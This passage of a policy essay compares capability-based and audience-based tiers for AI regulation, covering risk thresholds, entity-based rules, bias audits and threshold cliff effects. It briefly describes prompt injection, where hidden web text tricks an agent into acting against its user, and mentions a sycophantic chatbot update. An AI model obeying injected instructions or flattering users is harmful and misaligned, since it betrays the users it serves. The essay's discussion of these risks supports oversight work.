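*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, gives the best general argument for two ladders. It recommends choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should use test results for that ability. If they are worried about large-scale harm from wide adoption, they should use a measure of impact, such as the number of users. The report also concludes, as earlier researchers did, that no single measure is adequate for every purpose.

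With two ladders, the companion app gets suitable duties only because the lower rung counts hours of use as well as users. The other designs could also count hours, but the app's maker would then have to protect a model with modest capabilities as though it could help someone build a weapon.

A reach duty would not stop the bot network, because the duty could apply only to the network's operator, who would ignore it. Moving the model up a tier would burden its law-abiding users, while copies already downloaded would keep working. The platforms that host the 5,000 accounts are better placed to act, because they can see who follows the accounts and can remove the accounts themselves.

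### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how AI companies could use such thresholds.

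A risk threshold has to account for how many people have access to a model, which a capability threshold need not do, because that number affects how likely the harm is. Suppose a regulator decides that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that one user in a million wants to carry out such an attack, and that the model gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding that year.

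If a model has 100 million users, about 100 of them are would-be attackers. Together they add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, which is ten times the limit. With 5,000 users, the same model adds a chance of about 1 in 20 million. A larger audience is more likely to include a malicious user, and one is enough to cause a disaster.

The lower figure assumes that nobody steals the model and that its users are no more dangerous than average. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises existing capability thresholds because they specify little about who may obtain a capability. For a small audience, who the users are can matter more than how many there are. Five thousand scientists whose identities the developer has checked are probably safer than 500 anonymous customers.

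Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle but too unreliable to use alone. There have been few AI incidents to learn from, and the worst future ones may be unlike any so far. In the example, if one user in 10,000 were a would-be attacker instead of one in a million, the risk would be about 100 times as high. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose the lower figure.

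They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. In the example, a developer with 100 million users could allow each would-be attacker at most a 1 in a million chance of success. With 5,000 users, the same limit on total risk would allow a 1 in 50 chance. A public chatbot therefore needs much stronger refusals and monitoring than a restricted research tool, even if both use the same model. The ladders should be linked here, so that a dangerous capability can require tighter safeguards when the audience is larger. A model with a small audience should still have the same protection against theft, because a thief could give it to anyone.

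Developers also have to decide what to compare their model with. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies increasingly measure the risk a model adds to some baseline, but that they choose different baselines. If five popular chatbots share a political slant, each company could say that its users would get the same slant elsewhere, so its own product adds no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

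### Tiers based on expected harm

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised to work towards a common standard. They define tiers by expected harm, with safeguards for each tier chosen in advance. In one of their illustrations, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance isn't. They also want assessors to consider the abilities of a system's users and the conditions of use, as well as capability tests.

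This works best for harms that people already count, such as losses from cyberattacks. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can put useful numbers on damage to what they call the information environment. The earlier election example supports their doubt, since the plausible range for one assistant's effect included helping the other candidate.

For such harms, they suggest describing bad outcomes in advance. A system would reach the top tier if one of these outcomes fully occurred, and a lower tier if only part of it did. A regulator could, for instance, move an assistant up one tier if an audit finds that its answers consistently favour a party, and to the top tier if its owner is hiding the slant during an election. These signs are easier to check than the number of votes changed, and a regulator could act on them before election day.

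They also describe two ways to choose safeguards. A company could have a risk budget and pick any combination of measures that keeps it within the limit, or a regulator could require particular measures whatever they cost. A budget encourages companies to find cheaper safeguards, but it requires an estimate of how much each one reduces risk. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm a bias audit or researcher access prevents, so requiring particular measures seems better for the reach ladder for now.

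### Regulating the company, the model or the use

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI rules should mainly apply to companies rather than to models or uses. One possible trigger for these rules is a company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's own processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can assess medicines one at a time, by contrast, because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it.

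Regulating companies would make it less important to decide what counts as a new model. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 changed an existing model, so a rule that applied only to new ones could have missed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could be required to disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or a risk of severe harm, whatever they call it. This requirement might not have covered the update, since OpenAI didn't expect it to be harmful.

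Spending is a poor measure of reach, though. A company could build a chatbot with 100 million users on somebody else's model and spend far less than $1 billion on research. The companion app and the propagandist would almost certainly not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more sceptical about general measures of company size. A threshold based on staff numbers could miss small firms that build influential models, while including a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the retailer but could still miss a small firm that trains a powerful model cheaply.

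Rules based on use can have the opposite problem of covering too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a business might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. A narrower rule for emotional companionship or election advice could still be useful, since it could cover a risky service while its audience was small.

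Capability and reach tiers can apply to different companies, with capability duties fitting the company that controls the model and reach duties fitting the company that runs the service. Suppose a companion app runs on another firm's model. The model's developer can test the model for dangerous capabilities and protect it from theft, but the app's maker is in a better position to notice that a user has been talking to the app for ten hours a day.

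### Catastrophes with and without an audience

Even Röttger and colleagues, who favour considering reach, don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If a top tier is meant to prevent catastrophes, a popular chatbot with modest abilities doesn't belong there. This is a good argument against the either-or design, but a weaker one against a separate reach ladder, because governments regulate many products that couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as payday loans.

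The claim is also less convincing for agents than for chatbots. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an attack on a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies could cause dramatic harm, even if the system had no catastrophic abilities of its own. One such attack is prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into acting against its user. If a page did this to 0.1% of the agents on a service with 100 million users, it could compromise 100,000 people's accounts.

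These two positions are compatible. Röttger and colleagues were considering chat assistants' gradual influence on beliefs, not models used in critical settings. A popular assistant that can spend its users' money may call for stronger duties than an equally popular one that can only talk.

Another objection is that a model can help one person do great harm without any audience. Chin describes a direct path from a capable model to a malicious user who carries out a biological or chemical attack. This objection is decisive against replacing capability with reach, and against any formula in which a small audience can offset a dangerous ability. It doesn't apply to two separate ladders, one for capability and one for reach, because a frontier model keeps its capability duties however few users it has.

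### Attention, cost and small operators

User thresholds could also divert regulators from frontier risks, as Röttger and colleagues warn. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar complaint about computation thresholds that come to cover too many models, because few people in government understand the technology.

A high reach threshold would limit the work, since Röttger and colleagues expect a few models to have many millions of users and most to have very few. A government could also give the reach ladder to a different regulator, such as one that already supervises social networks. But the two regulators would still compete for the same scarce specialists. A country with only 20 people able to assess advanced AI might reasonably assign all of them to dangerous capabilities first.

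Companies may see a user threshold as a penalty for success. In a paper on the AI Act negotiations, Google (2023) asked the EU to reject a separate tier for "general purpose systems at scale", saying the tier would overlap with other parts of the law and create legal uncertainty. It also called user numbers and computing power unsuitable as criteria. Google had an interest in avoiding a tier based on audience size, but the concern about overlap is reasonable. A regulator could reduce the burden by accepting one audit for several laws.

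Large companies can also spread the cost over more people. An audit costing $2 million a year would come to 2 cents per user for the popular chatbot and $10 per user for the companion app. This is a good reason to reserve the expensive duties for the upper rung.

User thresholds exempt small malicious operators. A scammer with 300 victims would have no duties under the reach ladder, and probably none under the capability ladder either. Tiers are a poor tool for catching people who intend to break the law. But many of the harmful uses are already illegal, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and police and platforms can investigate them whatever the size of the audience.

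Small services that cause harm by accident are easier to deal with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system for reporting AI incidents that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The system would start with a short list of clearly defined harms, so that officials don't receive more reports than they can read. If the list included serious self-harm encouraged by a chatbot, the family of someone who used a tiny companion app could report it, and a regulator could investigate long before the app reached a threshold.

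### Benefits and political control

A system with a larger audience also benefits more people. Caputo and colleagues think risk tiers should eventually consider the benefits people would lose if a company held back a system. For now, they recommend focusing on harm, because researchers can't yet compare harms and benefits well. For example, it is hard to say how much protection against a terrorist attack should count against a faster search for new medicines.

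Most of the reach duties don't require such a comparison, because the chatbot remains available while auditors test it and researchers study its data. Staged changes are an exception, because delaying a good update can do harm. If OpenAI had been required to try its improved GPT-5 on 1% of users for two weeks, the other 99% would have spent that time with a version that handled conversations about suicide less well.

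A staging rule should therefore let companies release urgent safety fixes faster. But they would be tempted to call every update urgent, so a regulator would have to check some of these decisions afterwards.

Bias audits are more contentious. Röttger and colleagues warn that some jurisdictions regard bias and discrimination as political or social issues rather than technical safety issues. If officials decide which answers are unbiased, they can push a popular chatbot towards their own views. Independent auditors could limit this power by publishing what they find without prescribing the right answers. They could ask a chatbot to write letters for and against the same policies, then compare how often it refuses, how many errors it makes and how strong the arguments are. Choosing the policies would still involve judgement, so it would help to have several auditors with different political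 views.

The reach ladder here does not score mobilisation, because a mobilisation test could give officials even more power over dissent. The ladder would miss a small service that was unusually good at getting crowds to act, unless the service also broke rules against deception.

### Cliffs at the threshold

The reach ladder creates a cliff effect. A chatbot with 49.9 million users would have few duties, and one with 50.1 million would have all of them, although their risks are practically the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides systems into separate groups.

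A sharp threshold encourages companies to stay just below it. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, warns that developers might design models to fall below a computation threshold without making them any safer. To stay below a user threshold, a company could split one chatbot into two brands with 30 million users each. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with firms that split up to avoid rules, such as treating companies under common control as one. A regulator could similarly add up the users of all similar services with the same owner.

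Adding more tiers would make each increase in duties smaller. A company might have to publish its user numbers at 10 million users, commission a yearly bias audit at 30 million, and start introducing changes in stages and giving researchers access at 50 million. It could prepare for each duty as it grew, but rules with many tiers are harder to follow and give companies more thresholds to dispute.

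Measurement errors matter most near a threshold. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer whose size depends on the likely error. If a count could be 10% too low, a service with 50 million users might report only 45 million, so duties meant to apply at 50 million should begin at a reported 45 million. They recommend larger buffers in higher tiers, where a mistake would be more serious.

A service whose audience moved between 49 and 51 million could gain and lose its duties every few months. Röttger and colleagues suggest that providers required to report their user numbers should keep doing so until they can show they have fallen below the reporting threshold. The reach ladder could go further and keep its duties in place until a service had spent six months below 40 million.

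### Moving up as the audience grows

Regulators also have to consider when they can know each number. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts and test the model's capabilities once it is under way, but it learns the model's impact only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that some duties make little sense if they take effect too late. If a chatbot becomes popular a year after release, its maker can't choose the training data more carefully. The maker can still begin audits, monitoring and staged changes, which is another reason to put those duties on the reach ladder.

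A model's capability tier can also fall while its reach grows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under a moving threshold like this, a model can drop out of the top capability tier because its rivals improve. A two-year-old model inside a popular chatbot might do so in the same month that it enters the top tier for reach.

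Caputo and colleagues recommend assigning tiers repeatedly, from before training until after release, and reassessing a system when the threats around it change. A much larger audience should count as such a change. If the invented frontier model became the default in the chatbot with 100 million users, its audience and the number of would-be attackers in the earlier example would both grow 20,000-fold overnight. The developer could foresee this, so it should have to reassess the model's refusals and monitoring before making the switch.
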